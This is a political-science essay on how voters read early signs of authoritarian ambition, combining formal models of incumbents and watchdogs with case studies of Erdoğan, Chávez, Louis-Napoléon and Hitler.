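In Miller's model, the incumbent leaves democracy alone only if elections are competitive enough. If he is almost sure to lose, a power grab is his only hope of staying in office. If he is almost sure to win, the opposition raises the alarm so often that voters discount it, which makes a power grab less risky. A public that is more willing to defend democracy can make this worse, because the opposition then gains more from a false alarm.

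Watchdogs such as courts and newspapers have a related problem when voters suspect some of them of malice. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* reports that the political scientists Gulotty and Luo found that watchdogs can lose credibility by being more cautious. If 20 of 100 watchdogs are malicious and always criticize the government, and 30 honest ones also criticize it, 40% of the critics are malicious. If the honest ones then demand stronger proof and only 10 speak up, two-thirds of the critics are malicious, and voters have more reason to dismiss them all.

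Even people who want to defend democracy may disagree about whether it is under threat and how imminent the threat is. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this regime uncertainty, and notes that threats are harder for these people to interpret when they come through seemingly legal and democratic procedures.

### Voters who see the danger and accept it

Voters may not be fooled. In a model that Svolik published in 2020, informed voters can see the incumbent manipulating elections and dislike it, but some still vote for him because they prefer his policies. These voters tolerate more manipulation when the parties are further apart. Each voter counts manipulation of size ρ as a loss of ρ², so one who would lose 0.5 from the other side's policies tolerates manipulation of up to 0.71, while one who would lose only 0.1 tolerates up to 0.32.

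Luo and Przeworski (2019), in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, argue that citizens "knowingly consent" to the erosion of democracy when they find the incumbent highly appealing. Voters in their model value democracy only as a way to get better governments later. The model also allows for an incumbent whom citizens oppose no matter who the challenger is, and who can stay in office only by undermining democracy. The incumbent does not need to conceal his ambition in either case. In the first, his supporters take it seriously and vote for him anyway.

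The same voters can be unsure whether a leader is an autocrat and also be willing to accept some reform from a known one. In the simplified closet-autocrat model, voters with β at 0.4 who see a 10% chance of an autocrat accept a reform of 0.73. They would accept 0.4 even from a known autocrat, so uncertainty explains only the remaining 0.33. Willingness to accept a known autocrat can explain less in the full model, which, as Nalepa describes it, assumes that voters always put democracy ahead of policy.

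Researchers could test the accounts against each other by giving a random half of voters convincing evidence of what a leader intends. If the evidence raised voters' estimate of the probability that he was an autocrat from 10% to 90%, the limit in the example would fall from 0.73 to 0.42, and many should stop supporting him. Voters who had known all along would learn nothing new and keep supporting him. Researchers would need to measure opinions and votes separately because, as Jacob points out in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?*, people can disapprove of undemocratic conduct without withdrawing their support.

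Another test is to compare attacks on democracy that differ in how easily voters can recognize them. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* proposes a framework for this, and its outline, *Conceptual Framework*, contrasts arresting opposition politicians with stacking constitutional courts. If incumbents keep votes because voters don't recognize the attacks, they should lose far more votes for the arrests than for equally damaging changes to the courts. If voters knowingly accept the damage, the difference should be small.

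In Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election, the AKP lost, ordered a rerun on the grounds of irregularities, and lost again by much more. Svolik's analysis, as Grillo and colleagues describe it, attributes the larger loss more to higher opposition turnout and AKP voters staying home than to voters switching sides. AKP supporters could hardly have missed the rerun, so the small role of switching supports the view that many saw the attack on the election and accepted it. But some may have believed the party's claims of irregularities, in which case they did not knowingly accept an attack.

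A change of government allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can ask the same people about the same conduct when their own side is in power and when it is not. *Democratic hypocrisy in practice* (Stanley 2026) uses a panel of Poles interviewed three times, over a period that includes the end of PiS rule. Someone who condemned an act by PiS and later excused the same act by a party he supported probably understood what the act was. He might still trust his own party's intentions more, so researchers would also have to ask what he thought each party intended.

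Poland's election results fit both the view that voters misjudged PiS's intentions and the view that they knew them all along. Folsz and Nalepa (2023), in *Legacies of Authoritarian Resistance and Present-day Democratic Resilience in Poland*, report that the party's vote rose from 37.6% in 2015 to 43.6% in 2019, after it had begun to remake the courts, and that it lost power in 2023. Voters may have believed PiS was a party of sincere reformers and then learned otherwise. But in its second term PiS restricted abortion as well as the work of judges and journalists, so voters who had always been sure of its intentions could have left because they disliked its policies.

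## Erdoğan: moderate promises and three explanations of what followed

Turkish voters in 2002 had more to judge Erdoğan by than the voters in the closet-autocrat model, who see only one proposal. He had been in politics since the 1970s, and for most of that time he had not sounded like a moderate.

### From Islamist youth politics to prime minister

Erdoğan started out in the youth wing of Milli Görüş (National Outlook), the Islamist movement of Necmettin Erbakan. As Hintz recounts, the Constitutional Court dissolved two of Erbakan's parties after the coups of 1971 and 1980, and each time the movement came back under a new name.

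Erdoğan became mayor of Istanbul in 1994 as the candidate of the next of these parties, Welfare. He won 25.19% of the vote, according to the Greek news site Pontos News. MEMRI, an American group that translates Middle Eastern media, has compiled remarks that Turkish newspapers attributed to him as mayor. He reportedly thanked God that he and his allies were for sharia (November 1994), called himself the imam of Istanbul (January 1995) and wanted to ban alcohol (May 1996). The newspaper reports date from those years, but a list like this leaves out anything dull or conciliatory that he said.

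His conduct in office was milder. He had campaigned on closing the city's brothels and nightclubs, but after two months he dropped the subject and turned to air pollution, water and garbage trucks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's June 1996 report *The Mild Face of Radical Islam?* A hotel receptionist told the paper that everyone had panicked when he won, but that he might now vote for him. A veteran journalist instead called the change *takiye*, which means acting in a way you don't believe in. The paper also suggested that Erdoğan might not want to risk a clash with the army. People were already arguing about whether he was hiding something or merely constrained six years before he won national power.

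Erbakan became prime minister that month. In February 1997 the National Security Council, through which the generals influenced governments, gave him 18 directives for rolling back religion in public life. His coalition collapsed in June, and the Constitutional Court dissolved Welfare in 1998. That same year, a state security court convicted Erdoğan of inciting religious hatred for a 1997 speech in which he recited lines comparing mosques to barracks and minarets to bayonets. He said the words came from a poem and targeted nobody. He spent four months in prison and for a time could not hold office.

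In August 2001 the movement's younger reformers broke with Erbakan's old guard and founded the AKP. They claimed to have taken off the "shirt" of Milli Görüş, as the Turkish news site Bianet describes it, and called themselves conservative democrats who opposed politics based on religion. Such moderation is weak evidence of concealed ambition, since Lula also softened his program to win Brazil's presidency in 2002 and left when his terms ended. Erdoğan also had reason to fear the courts if he sounded like Erbakan. If he still held his old religious views, then hiding them was preference falsification.

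The AKP won 34.3% of the vote in November 2002. Because parties below 10% got no seats, this gave it 66% of parliament, just short of the two-thirds it needed to change the constitution alone (Somer 2025, *A Long Battle*). Erdoğan still could not take a seat, so parliament passed constitutional amendments to allow him to. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer vetoed them as tailored to one man, but gave way when parliament passed them again (Dawn 2003, *Way cleared for Erdogan*). Erdoğan became prime minister in March 2003.

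His government's main promise abroad was to take Turkey into the European Union. This implied promises about courts and the press, because the entry criteria include the rule of law and respect for rights. Parliament passed nine packages of reforms between 2002 and 2004. They reduced the National Security Council to an advisory body and removed its seats on the boards that oversaw universities and broadcasting. Reforms in the same period ended military courts' jurisdiction over civilians and abolished the state security courts, one of which had jailed Erdoğan. In 2004 the European Commission praised the government's "great determination".

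### The tram remark

Erdoğan's critics like to quote him as saying that democracy is a tram, which you ride to your stop and then get off. Bianet traces the idea to an interview he gave the journalist Nilgün Cerrahoğlu on 14 July 1996, about two weeks after Erbakan took office. The interview was titled "Democracy is not an aim for us, it is a tool". But Bianet's source for the tram comparison is a newspaper column from July 2020.

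Other accounts differ. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Keep Calm, Erdogan* (2013) reports that he said it to an unnamed journalist from the daily *Milliyet*, probably in the same interview. Hazama (2026), in *Understanding the Rise and Strains of Erdoğan’s Political Dominance in Turkey*, gives the year as 1996 and calls the tram a streetcar. Hintz quotes a version without a tram, in which democracy can never be a goal and is merely a "vehicle". The Turkish word *araç* means both "tool" and "vehicle", so this may be the remark from Cerrahoğlu's title. Hintz places it in his years as mayor but cites a newspaper report from March 2011, so either he repeated it as prime minister or the report was quoting the old interview.

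Erdoğan has not disowned the comparison. According to Cumhuriyet's *Press freedom interpretation that will pass into history from Erdoğan*, he blamed the translation when an Israeli television interviewer asked him about a version with a train during his presidency. He said he had meant that leaders who lose an election must know when to get off. That explanation is hard to reconcile with calling democracy a tool.

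It is therefore very likely that he called democracy a means in 1996, and fairly likely that he mentioned a tram, though none of these accounts quotes the tram remark from the original interview. It is much less clear what he meant by the stop. In the part of the interview that Bianet describes, he spoke of change rooted in the nation's soul and agreed that this meant Islam. That is a religious aim and does not show how long he wanted to rule. He also made the remark on the record to a journalist while he was mayor of Turkey's largest city, so if it did reveal his plans, he had stated them publicly and the public discounted them.

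### The embassy cable of January 2004

On 20 January 2004, about a week before Erdoğan visited Washington, US Embassy Ankara (2004) sent home a confidential assessment of him. The diplomats listed five traits that they believed made him likely to misjudge politics: overbearing pride, "unbridled ambition", an "authoritarian loner streak", an "overweening desire to stay in power" and a distrust of women. They attributed his ambition to a belief that God had chosen him to lead Turkey. Their source was Mustafa Bilginer, a close confidant of Erdoğan and his wife from 1997 to 2003, who was drafting a book about Erdoğan's character. They also cited a Koranic allusion in a speech Erdoğan gave to his party in October 2003.

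They nevertheless concluded that he was the "only partner" who could advance the American vision of a successful, democratic Turkey in Europe. He faced no credible opponent, and they thought his reforms would substantially strengthen democracy if he fully carried them out. The embassy seems to have worried mainly that his character would make him govern badly. It thought, for example, that his wish to stay in power made him fearful and slow to decide.

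The diplomats blamed the suspicion of a hidden Islamist agenda partly on the party's poor public relations, which its secular opponents exploited. But they also listed appointments that had alarmed the army and judges, including that of a senior official who stood by a 1995 article questioning the relevance of the Republic. Erdoğan's former spiritual leader had complained to them that Erdoğan had left radical Islamist circles and, as a radical with that grievance, he had little reason to help Erdoğan look moderate.

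The cable is better evidence than any memoir because it is a private record from the time. It shows that outsiders noticed Erdoğan's ambition early and backed him anyway, an example of discounting. It is weaker evidence of concealment, because the diplomats gave their own judgment and that of a former confidant who was writing a book. They reported no private statement in which Erdoğan said he wanted to rule without limits.

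### Secularists and liberals

Secularists who warned of a hidden agenda could cite Erdoğan's speeches as mayor, but they also had a good argument that the government was using European standards to weaken the bodies that had removed Erbakan. In May 2003 a secularist writer warned that Turkey was liquidating its army by way of EU democracy. In support of this view, Hintz notes that the areas where EU reports kept finding too little progress, such as civilian control of the gendarmerie, posed no direct threat to the AKP. An EU ministerial official also told Hintz that one package of constitutional amendments had nothing to do with the EU, but was already on the ministry's desk and needed a justification.

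Some critics based their case on the party's own words. In *AKP'nin Demokrasi Söylemi ve Muhafazakarlık*, Doğanay found an instrumental view of democracy alongside the language of tolerance and participation in how the AKP talked about "conservative democracy" after the 2002 election.

The secularists were right that Erdoğan would become very hard to remove. But much of their fear was about religious law, and Turkey instead came under one man's rule. They also had a poor record of judging danger. The army had removed elected governments in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997, often in the name of secularism, and the courts had closed one Islamist party after another. Warnings convey little when they come from people who raise the alarm so readily, as with the opposition in Miller's model. Experts' anti-pluralism scores for the AKP offer a less partisan test.

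The liberals who backed Erdoğan had an argument that did not depend on his sincerity. They saw the generals as the proven threat to elected government, and the AKP had both the votes and a selfish reason to remove them from politics. Can Paker, who headed a leading think tank, argued that the new middle class behind the party wanted welfare and freedom, so the party had to democratize to stay in power. He told Hürriyet Daily News, in *AKP won’t adopt authoritarian rule out of fear of losing votes*, that outside pressure would also keep it from turning authoritarian. As late as September 2011, the sociologist Nilüfer Göle told DeVries (2011), in *Shifting Identities and the Stakes of Turkish Democracy*, that she still saw the AKP as a conservative democratic movement with roots in the 1950s, though she acknowledged the many suspicions.

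This reasoning was sound as long as the pressures lasted. In the closet-autocrat model, liberals had a high β, meaning they wanted so much change that a fairly large risk was worth taking. They were wrong to treat the pressures as permanent. By June 2011, *Turkey’s Islamist AK Party Wins Third Term of Single-Party Rule* (Chislett, 2011) already described the EU negotiations as moribund.

Liberals faced their hardest choice in September 2010, in a referendum on a package of constitutional amendments. The package expanded some democratic rights, but it also let the government and its allies choose many new judges. Many liberals voted for it under the slogan "It's not enough, but yes", and secularists have not forgiven them for it. Somer argues that the AKP deliberately hid the change to judicial appointments among the expanded rights. But a sincere reformer might have proposed much the same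 package, as in the Polish case.

Another, less sinister reading is that Erdoğan meant what he said about democracy but meant less by it than his listeners assumed. During the protests of 2013, Ülgen (2013), in *Erdogan's Fetishism of the National Will*, blamed his troubles on a shallow interpretation of democracy. A man who thinks that winning elections entitles him to govern as he likes can promise democracy sincerely and still remove the courts' checks on his power. His supporters defend him in similar terms. Daily Sabah (2017), a pro-government newspaper, argued that he had always believed in democratic processes, and cited his victory over the generals and his election wins as proof.

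### Signs of a plan before 2007

If Erdoğan hid his aim, private remarks or early preparations might show it. If the army and the courts held him back, his boldest moves should have come soon after each one weakened. If the aim grew in office, he should have become bolder after events that frightened him, especially the protests and corruption inquiry of 2013 and the coup attempt of 2016.

Somer recounts that between 2002 and 2006 the government made partisan appointments to state bodies and eroded parliament's oversight of the budget. Somer also shows Turkey's democracy scores starting to fall in 2004, while the EU was praising the reforms. The scores come from V-Dem, which began collecting expert ratings only in the 2010s, so the experts who rated 2004 already knew something of what came next. A wish to stay in power for good is not the only explanation for the government's early steps.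 Most governments reward their friends with jobs. Judges had also closed four of the AKP's predecessor parties, so even a leader who fully intended to accept defeat would have wanted friendlier judges.

Erdoğan also said openly in 2003 that he wanted a stronger office. Gönenç and Kontacı, in a review of constitutional developments in that period, report that he told a television program in early May that his "desire" in politics was a presidential or semi-presidential system. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Erdogan Seeks U.S.-Like Presidential System* (2016) dates what may be the same statement to a month after he became prime minister, and adds that he had the American model in mind. If he had been secretly planning to concentrate power in a presidency, he would probably not have said on television in his first months in office that he wanted a presidential system.

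But an American president faces a separately elected Congress, independent courts and a limit of two terms. Somer judges that the presidency Erdoğan obtained in 2017 lacked proper checks and balances. Either Erdoğan already wanted a stronger presidency in 2003 than the one he described, or he came to want it later. No private record from those years has settled which. Hintz does not take a position on whether he planned his rise, and calls working out his initial intent "methodologically challenging".

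### When the army and the courts gave way

The idea that other institutions held him back fits the order of events well.

| Check on Erdoğan | How it weakened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The army | In April 2007 it posted a warning online against Abdullah Gül's candidacy for president, then did nothing when the AKP persisted | Mass trials of officers and secular intellectuals between 2008 and 2012 |
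| The presidency | Gül replaced Sezer in August 2007 | The new president readily approved the 2010 referendum |
| The Constitutional Court | In 2008 it came within one vote of closing the AKP, and the 2010 referendum then enlarged it | Judges challenged the government less often |
| His own party | He sidelined Gül in 2014 and forced out his prime minister, Ahmet Davutoğlu, in 2016 | The party's members of parliament did as he wished |

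The AKP called an early election in 2007 and raised its vote to 46.6%, which gave it a much stronger claim to speak for the country than it had in 2002. The trials that followed relied partly on forged evidence. A supposed 2003 coup plan, stored on compact discs, used Calibri, a typeface that Microsoft released only with its 2007 software. The 2010 referendum replaced a court of eleven regular and four substitute judges with one of seventeen regular judges, whom the president and an AKP-dominated parliament would choose.

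However, Erdoğan helped to weaken the checks on him. He had been working to reduce the army's power since 2003, but in 2007 and 2008 the army and the courts struck first. The army posted a warning online, and the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to ban his party, which almost half the voters had just supported. A leader facing such threats could want compliant judges simply to survive, like the insecure incumbent Cleary and Öztürk describe. Both attempts also failed, which showed him how weak his opponents were. These events are therefore consistent with an aim he had held all along or one he formed under attack.

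He also went after critics who posed no threat of a coup. In 2009 the tax authorities imposed a record fine on the Doğan group, which owned the country's largest newspapers and television channels. The journalist Can Dündar, who worked for the group's daily *Milliyet*, describes the fine as a way of silencing journalists like himself (*Can Dundar on the collapse of media in Turkey*, Dundar 2019).

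### After the protests and the corruption inquiry

In the summer of 2013, a small demonstration to save Istanbul's Gezi Park grew into nationwide protests against Erdoğan's government. That December, police and prosecutors linked to the Gülen movement, a religious network that had been his ally, publicized corruption allegations against him and members of his family and party. In July 2016, part of the army attempted a coup, apparently led by Gülenists. Erdoğan declared a state of emergency and, while it was still in force, won a referendum on the presidential system with 51.4% of the vote.

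These shocks came too late to explain why he wanted a stronger presidency. He had asked for it in 2003 and, according to the pro-government newspaper Star, raised it again after the 2011 election. The AKP won 326 of 550 seats in that election, too few to rewrite the constitution alone. The parties then spent two years drafting a new one together, and Somer attributes the failure of this effort partly to Erdoğan's insistence on a presidential system. The trials, the tax fine and the new judges also came before 2013. The coup attempt probably affected how far he went. For instance, a decree issued under the state of emergency abolished faculty votes for university rectors and let him appoint whomever he liked.

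The shocks may, however, explain why he came to need to stay in power. Before December 2013, leaving office would have meant losing his job, but afterwards it might also have exposed him and his family to prosecution. That is a much stronger version of the incentive that Baturo finds in leaders with poor prospects after office. Erdoğan's attempts to get around election results all came later. In June 2015 the AKP won 258 seats and lost its majority. Erdoğan, by then president, never gave the main opposition party a chance to form a government, and called a repeat election for November, which the AKP won. In 2019 his party forced the rerun in Istanbul. The columnist Fehmi Koru had told an American audience in 1996 that Turkey's Islamists were compatible with democracy. In *Elections determine who is in power, anyone believes otherwise is a fool…*, he wrote that even friends who had thought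 well of the AKP now doubted that it would leave if it lost, though he still believed it would.

This is the best evidence that the wish for indefinite rule came late, but it has a serious gap. The AKP had won every parliamentary election before June 2015, so Erdoğan had never had to choose between accepting a national defeat and resisting it, and he might have resisted a loss in 2007 too.

Since then he has had more reason to fear defeat. He won re-election in May 2023 by about four percentage points, and in March 2024 the opposition beat the AKP nationwide in local elections. A year later the authorities arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, whom many expected to run against him. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Trump links Erdoğan to ‘rigged elections,’ reviving scrutiny of Turkey’s vote security* lists İmamoğlu among several jailed rivals. In a parliamentary question to the government,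 the opposition politician Gergerlioğlu said that by June 2025 a pollster had asked Turks about Erdoğan remaining president for life. Erdoğan has denied that the presidential system was a matter of personal ambition, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

On this record, Erdoğan seems to have declared his ambition for a powerful presidency early, but he could not act on it until the army and courts had weakened. He seems more likely to have developed the wish never to leave later, probably after 2013, though he may have had it from the start. In April 2026 Hazama described a president who still dominated Turkish politics but struggled to deliver economic stability. Erdoğan's term runs until 2028, and the constitution allows him another only if parliament calls an early election or changes the rules.

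## Chávez: an ambition that was declared and then discounted

Venezuelans who voted in December 1998 already knew that Hugo Chávez had once tried to take power by force. He had hidden that plot from his superiors for about ten years. After it failed, he spoke openly about his aims. As a candidate he softened some of them but kept promising an assembly with the power to dissolve Congress.

### A secret cell, a failed coup and a speech in Havana

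Chávez became an army officer in 1975. At 23 he formed a small movement that came to nothing, and in 1982 he founded another, the Revolutionary Bolivarian Movement-200, inside the army. Gopinath (2000), who profiled him for the magazine *Institutional Investor*, writes that the plotters had to wait until they commanded their own troops. In 1991 Chávez got his first command, a parachute battalion near Caracas.

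In February 1992 Chávez's men tried to capture President Carlos Andrés Pérez at the presidential palace. Fourteen soldiers died in the coup attempt before Chávez surrendered. The government gave him a minute on television to tell the other rebels to lay down their arms. He said they had not achieved their objectives "for now", and the broadcast made him famous. He spent two years in prison, until Rafael Caldera, who became president in February 1994, dropped the case against him.

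Chávez's secret cell clearly concealed a plan to seize power, but that does not settle how long he meant to keep power or what limits he would have accepted. The best clue to his intentions is a set of decrees that the plotters had drafted. Brewer-Carías (1998), in *Los candidatos presidenciales ante la Academia*, told anyone who doubted that the coup was undemocratic to reread the decrees.

Chávez visited Havana in 1994, and Fidel Castro met him at the airport. PanAm Post, a news site strongly opposed to Chávez, quotes from a video of the televised speech he gave there. He called Cuba a bastion of Latin American dignity that his movement should follow. He wanted a constituent assembly to lay new foundations for the republic, and said the movement had not ruled out using the army's weapons to bring change. He also described a project of 20 to 40 years that would take in the rest of Latin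 America. That was the length of the project rather than a forecast of his own rule, and revolutionaries often expect their work to outlast them.

He was almost as open at home. In his 1996 program, *Agenda Alternativa Bolivariana*, since reissued by Venezuela's planning ministry (MPPP), he complained that the "old model" refused to die and attacked free-market rhetoric. His biographer Alberto Barrera says in Frontline's *The Hugo Chavez Show* (2008) that Chávez still believed in an armed solution after he left prison, and that a veteran politician, Luis Miquilena, talked him into running for office. If so, he had changed his mind about how to win power by the time he ran, but that is no evidence that his plans for using it had changed.

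### What he said as a candidate

On 11 August 1998, Chávez spoke to Venezuela's Academy of Political and Social Sciences and answered written questions from its members. Brewer-Carías, a constitutional lawyer who was then the academy's president, published the transcript before the election.

Chávez told the academicians that he wanted a peaceful and democratic revolution, and that they should not be afraid of the word "revolution". He proposed that an elected assembly of 100 to 150 members write a new constitution within six months. The assembly would answer to no existing institution and could dissolve Congress, depose the Supreme Court and remove the president. He said he was willing to submit his own mandate to it.

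One questioner asked whether such an assembly would concentrate all power in itself. Chávez said that he wanted the opposite, and proposed adding a fourth branch of government to fight corruption. He also recalled a television interviewer who had suggested that he wanted the assembly to let him govern for 40 years. He said this was impossible because voters would have to approve the new constitution, and Venezuelans would never accept a 40-year government or a new name for their country. He did not deny wanting to govern for that long. Sixteen months later, voters approved a constitution that, as CPJ, a press freedom group, records, renamed the country the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela.

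A sincere reformer could also have wanted an assembly, just as both types propose the same reform in the closet-autocrat model. Brewer-Carías was open to one, but he held that Congress must first amend the constitution to allow one, and that no assembly could alter certain principles, including that power must change hands. Chávez dismissed the first condition as a legalistic trap. Venezuelans could therefore have learned more from Chávez's refusal to accept limits on the assembly than from his wish for one.

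The evidence for his other promises is more mixed. Jorge Ramos, who interviewed him for the television network Univision in 1998, has given differing accounts of their conversation. In Univision's *The wizards of fake news*, he writes that Chávez assured him he would give up power within five years and would not try to nationalize private companies or the media. In Univision's *I see Trump, but I hear Chavez*, he writes that Chávez said he would "likely" hand over in five years, which is a weaker commitment. Chávez was promising only to follow the existing constitution, which set a five-year term and barred immediate re-election, and which he planned to have rewritten.

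| Subject | What Chávez said in 1998 | Record | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constitution | An assembly would write one and could dissolve Congress | Academy transcript | The assembly suspended Congress in 1999, and voters approved its constitution that December |
| Length of rule | He would leave within five years | Ramos's recollection | The 1999 constitution gave him six-year terms and one consecutive re-election, and a 2009 referendum removed the limit |
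| Socialism | "I'm not a socialist" | Television interview, as PanAm Post quotes it | He called for socialism in January 2005 |
| Nationalization | He would leave private companies alone | Ramos's recollection | From 2007 he nationalized telephone, electricity, cement and steel companies |
| The media | He would not take over private media | Ramos's recollection | In 2007 his government refused to renew the license of the television channel RCTV |
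| Exchange controls | He opposed them as an emergency measure to avoid if possible | Academy transcript | He imposed them in February 2003, after a long oil strike |

Chávez did what he had said he would do about the constitution, but he did the reverse on nearly everything else. All of those reversals except the longer presidential term came at least four years after the election. He may have been lying in 1998, or he may have changed his mind later. The Havana speech makes lying more plausible, especially since he told Ramos that Cuba was a dictatorship. But he did not call himself a socialist in the passages of the speech that PanAm Post quotes, and no private remark from 1998 has come to light in which he admitted to planning anything he denied in public.

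### Whether the coup of 2002 radicalized him

In April 2002, military officers and business leaders removed Chávez from office for about two days. His defenders argue that he had governed until then as a democratic reformer, and that the coup and the oil strike that followed radicalized him. Ramonet (2016), in *A Few Hours with Chávez*, attributes the coup to rich Venezuelans who had found they could not buy him. Ramonet, a left-wing editor who met Chávez in September 1999, sensed no personal ambition in him and considered the early charges of autocracy absurd.

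On the economy, the defence is fairly strong. In December 2000, Gopinath found Chávez more careful with public money than his conservative predecessors and noted that he had gone ahead with the market reforms he inherited. The controls, nationalizations and socialism came after the coup. In *Chavez steps up calls for socialism*, Munckton quotes him telling the World Social Forum in Brazil that only socialism could take a country beyond capitalism.

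But Gopinath's article also describes how much power he had gathered by then, and it appeared 16 months before the coup, so the coup cannot have influenced it. In April 1999 voters approved the assembly in a referendum, though fewer than four in ten turned out. Chávez's side then won 65.8% of the vote for the assembly, according to La Nación's *Chávez v. Maduro*, but the voting system gave it more than 90% of the seats. The assembly suspended the old Congress, created a new supreme court and approved his nominees to lead the court, the central bank and the national audit office. The authorities fired 200 judges on corruption charges. His supporters in the new Congress then gave him the power to make laws by decree.

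When Gopinath accused Chávez of concentrating power, he replied that he was dismantling a tyranny that had worn "a mask of democracy". He could point out that voters had endorsed each major step, and that the new constitution let them remove a president halfway through his term. That clause would have been a risk for someone determined to rule forever. Opponents used it to force a vote in 2004, after the electoral authorities had delayed them for months, and Chávez won.

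The coup also comes too late to explain his first extension of his own time in office. The 1999 constitution restarted the count of his terms, which allowed him to govern until January 2013 instead of February 2004. The coup may help explain why he later wanted no limit at all, because, as Cleary and Öztürk argue, an attempt to overthrow a president gives him more reason to fear losing office. In December 2007, he asked voters to abolish the limit on presidential terms as part of a large package of socialist reforms, and narrowly lost. Anyone who voted for him knew that he wanted to stay in office by February 2009, when he asked voters to abolish term limits for all elected offices and about 55% said yes.

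After Chávez became president, people close to him told Barrera and his co-author that he had everything worked out in advance. They were partly referring to his habit of rehearsing his outbursts of temper. His career up to 2000 supports the narrower claim that he planned to remove the institutions that could check a president, told voters so, and did it within two years. His wish to govern indefinitely could have come later.

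### Who warned, and why few listened

Chávez's superiors had suspected him well before the 1992 coup attempt. In December 1989 the army detained him and several other majors over an alleged plot against Pérez, but released them for lack of evidence. General Carlos Julio Peñaloza, then the army's commander, has since written that he warned Pérez about the conspirators. His account appeared long after Chávez had become president, so it should be read with the same caution as any memoir. But the detention did happen, and the army still gave Chávez his battalion less than two years later. Venezuela had had elected governments since 1958, so a successful coup must have seemed unlikely.

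Pérez warned in an August 1998 interview that Venezuela's future under Chávez would be a dictatorship, either Chávez's own or one that resulted from his coming to power. He added that business leaders did not support Chávez but had made his rise possible. Caracas Chronicles' *CAP's prophecy* translates the video of the interview.

The forecast was early, public and largely right, but few Venezuelans had reason to trust the man who made it. In 1989 the army had killed hundreds of people while putting down riots against his austerity program. Congress suspended him in 1993 so that he could stand trial on charges of embezzling $17 million, and the Supreme Court convicted him in 1996 of misusing public funds. He also had a personal grievance, since Chávez had tried to overthrow him. Like the opposition in Miller's model, he would probably have given the warning whether or not it was justified,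 so voters could learn little from it.

Brewer-Carías was more credible because he was not running for office and thought the old parties had brought the crisis on themselves. In September 1998 he wrote of authoritarian "siren songs" and of attempts to take over even the name of Simón Bolívar, the independence leader whom Chávez constantly invoked. He argued that most Venezuelans wanted radical change with freedom, but did not realize that they could lose that freedom if undemocratic leaders carried out the change. He complained that not even the media had reacted.

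Parts of the media were helping Chávez. Ramonet recalls that the editor of *El Nacional*, a leading newspaper, had campaigned for him and was still an enthusiastic supporter in September 1999, though the editor later became one of Chávez's strongest opponents. Cañizález (2018) describes a "honeymoon" between the president and the big media companies that lasted about two years. Businessmen who opposed Chávez took his aims seriously but told Ramonet that he was certain to fail, and some were counting on the United States to stop him.

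Others heard the warnings and hoped for the best. Toro (2023), in *Date with history*, writes that nobody alive in 1998 could have missed the signs, but admits that he wanted to believe Chávez would revitalize democracy. CiberCuba's *Venezuelan journalist recalls how Cubans warned about Chávez* (2026) reports the journalist's memory that Cuban exiles in Caracas were mocked for their warnings because Venezuela "would not be like Cuba". Both people are recalling events whose outcome they now know, so their accounts probably make the danger look more obvious than it was.

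Some of his supporters did not mind the danger. On election night a 35-year-old voter told a reporter he hoped Chávez would be "a democratic dictator", because he wanted order, peace and health care. The Miami Herald's *This is the day Venezuela changed* (2018) reprints that night's story, in which the US ambassador, John Maisto, said Washington would have to see Chávez's policies and appointments.

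### The threat he never made

The same story reports that two months earlier Chávez had threatened to "fry" the heads of his opponents. He never said this, although it became one of his most famous sayings. Caracas Chronicles' *Fake News Before That Was Even A Thing* (2018) traces the quote to an actor, Gonzalo Cuberos, who recorded it in September 1998 while imitating Chávez's voice. The recording was used in a television advertisement in which women stood around a cauldron of boiling oil. On 12 October Chávez complained to the electoral council and showed a video in which Cuberos described the recording session. The advertisement came off the air.

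The video came from Chávez's campaign, which had an obvious interest in it. But Caracas Chronicles is critical of him, so its verdict that he was telling the truth is some evidence that he was.

In an interview that evening, the journalist Alfredo Peña asked Chávez about another line, which a columnist had quoted a month earlier. Chávez had supposedly promised at a rally to erase the "plague" of Democratic Action, Pérez's party, along with two other parties. He did not disown the remark, but he called it a metaphor for a political model. This quotation could have been used as an early sign of his hostility to opponents, but the invented threat was more vivid and spread further.

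People first believed the forgery without the benefit of hindsight, because it was easy to believe of a man who had led a coup. The *Miami Herald* printed it on election night, and two scholars repeated it as fact in a journal article in the spring of 1999, before Chávez had done much to anyone. People kept believing it because he went on to do so much damage to the old parties that the words seemed to fit. A biographer who collected his early threats today would find this one in respectable publications from 1998 and 1999, so an early date is not enough to establish that a leader said something. Someone has to trace the words back to a recording or a witness.

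The fake may also have undermined genuine warnings. It allowed Chávez to present himself as the victim of a "dirty war", and viewers who learned that one alarming quotation was false had reason to doubt others.

### Two earlier plotters who won office lawfully

At the academy, Chávez defended his plan to bypass the usual procedure for changing the constitution by citing Adolf Hitler's legal reforms as proof that a leader could stay within the letter of the law and still commit a fraud. His critics could have drawn a less flattering comparison, since Hitler, like Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte in France, had failed at a coup and then reached power lawfully with the help of politicians who expected to control him.

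Louis-Napoléon, a nephew of Napoleon I, tried to start military revolts in 1836 and 1840. At his trial after the second attempt, he told the judges that he stood for the cause of the Empire. He received a life sentence, escaped in 1846, and two years later won the presidency of the new French republic with about three-quarters of the vote. He swore to remain faithful to the republic, whose constitution barred him from a second consecutive term.

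Alexis de Tocqueville, who was Louis-Napoléon's foreign minister in 1849, writes in his *Recollections* that established politicians had backed Louis-Napoléon less for his merits than for his presumed mediocrity. They expected a tool that they could use as they liked and break when they wished. When Tocqueville began that part of the book in September 1851, he already considered them badly mistaken. Adolphe Thiers, who had supported Louis-Napoléon, had told parliament that January that if it gave way to the president, the Empire was made. In July a proposal to let Louis-Napoléon run again won a majority but fell short of the three-quarters it needed. He seized power on 2 December and became emperor a year later.

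Louis-Napoléon announced his cause in court eight years before he took office, and his backers discounted it. The timing of his coup is less revealing, because he first tried to get the term limit changed lawfully and might have waited longer if he had succeeded.

Hitler was even more explicit. After his failed putsch in Munich in November 1923, he spent about a year in custody and then sought power through elections. In September 1930 he testified to Germany's highest court that his party would use constitutional means to gain power and would then give the state the form it considered right. His promise of legality reassured many people, although it covered only how he would gain power.

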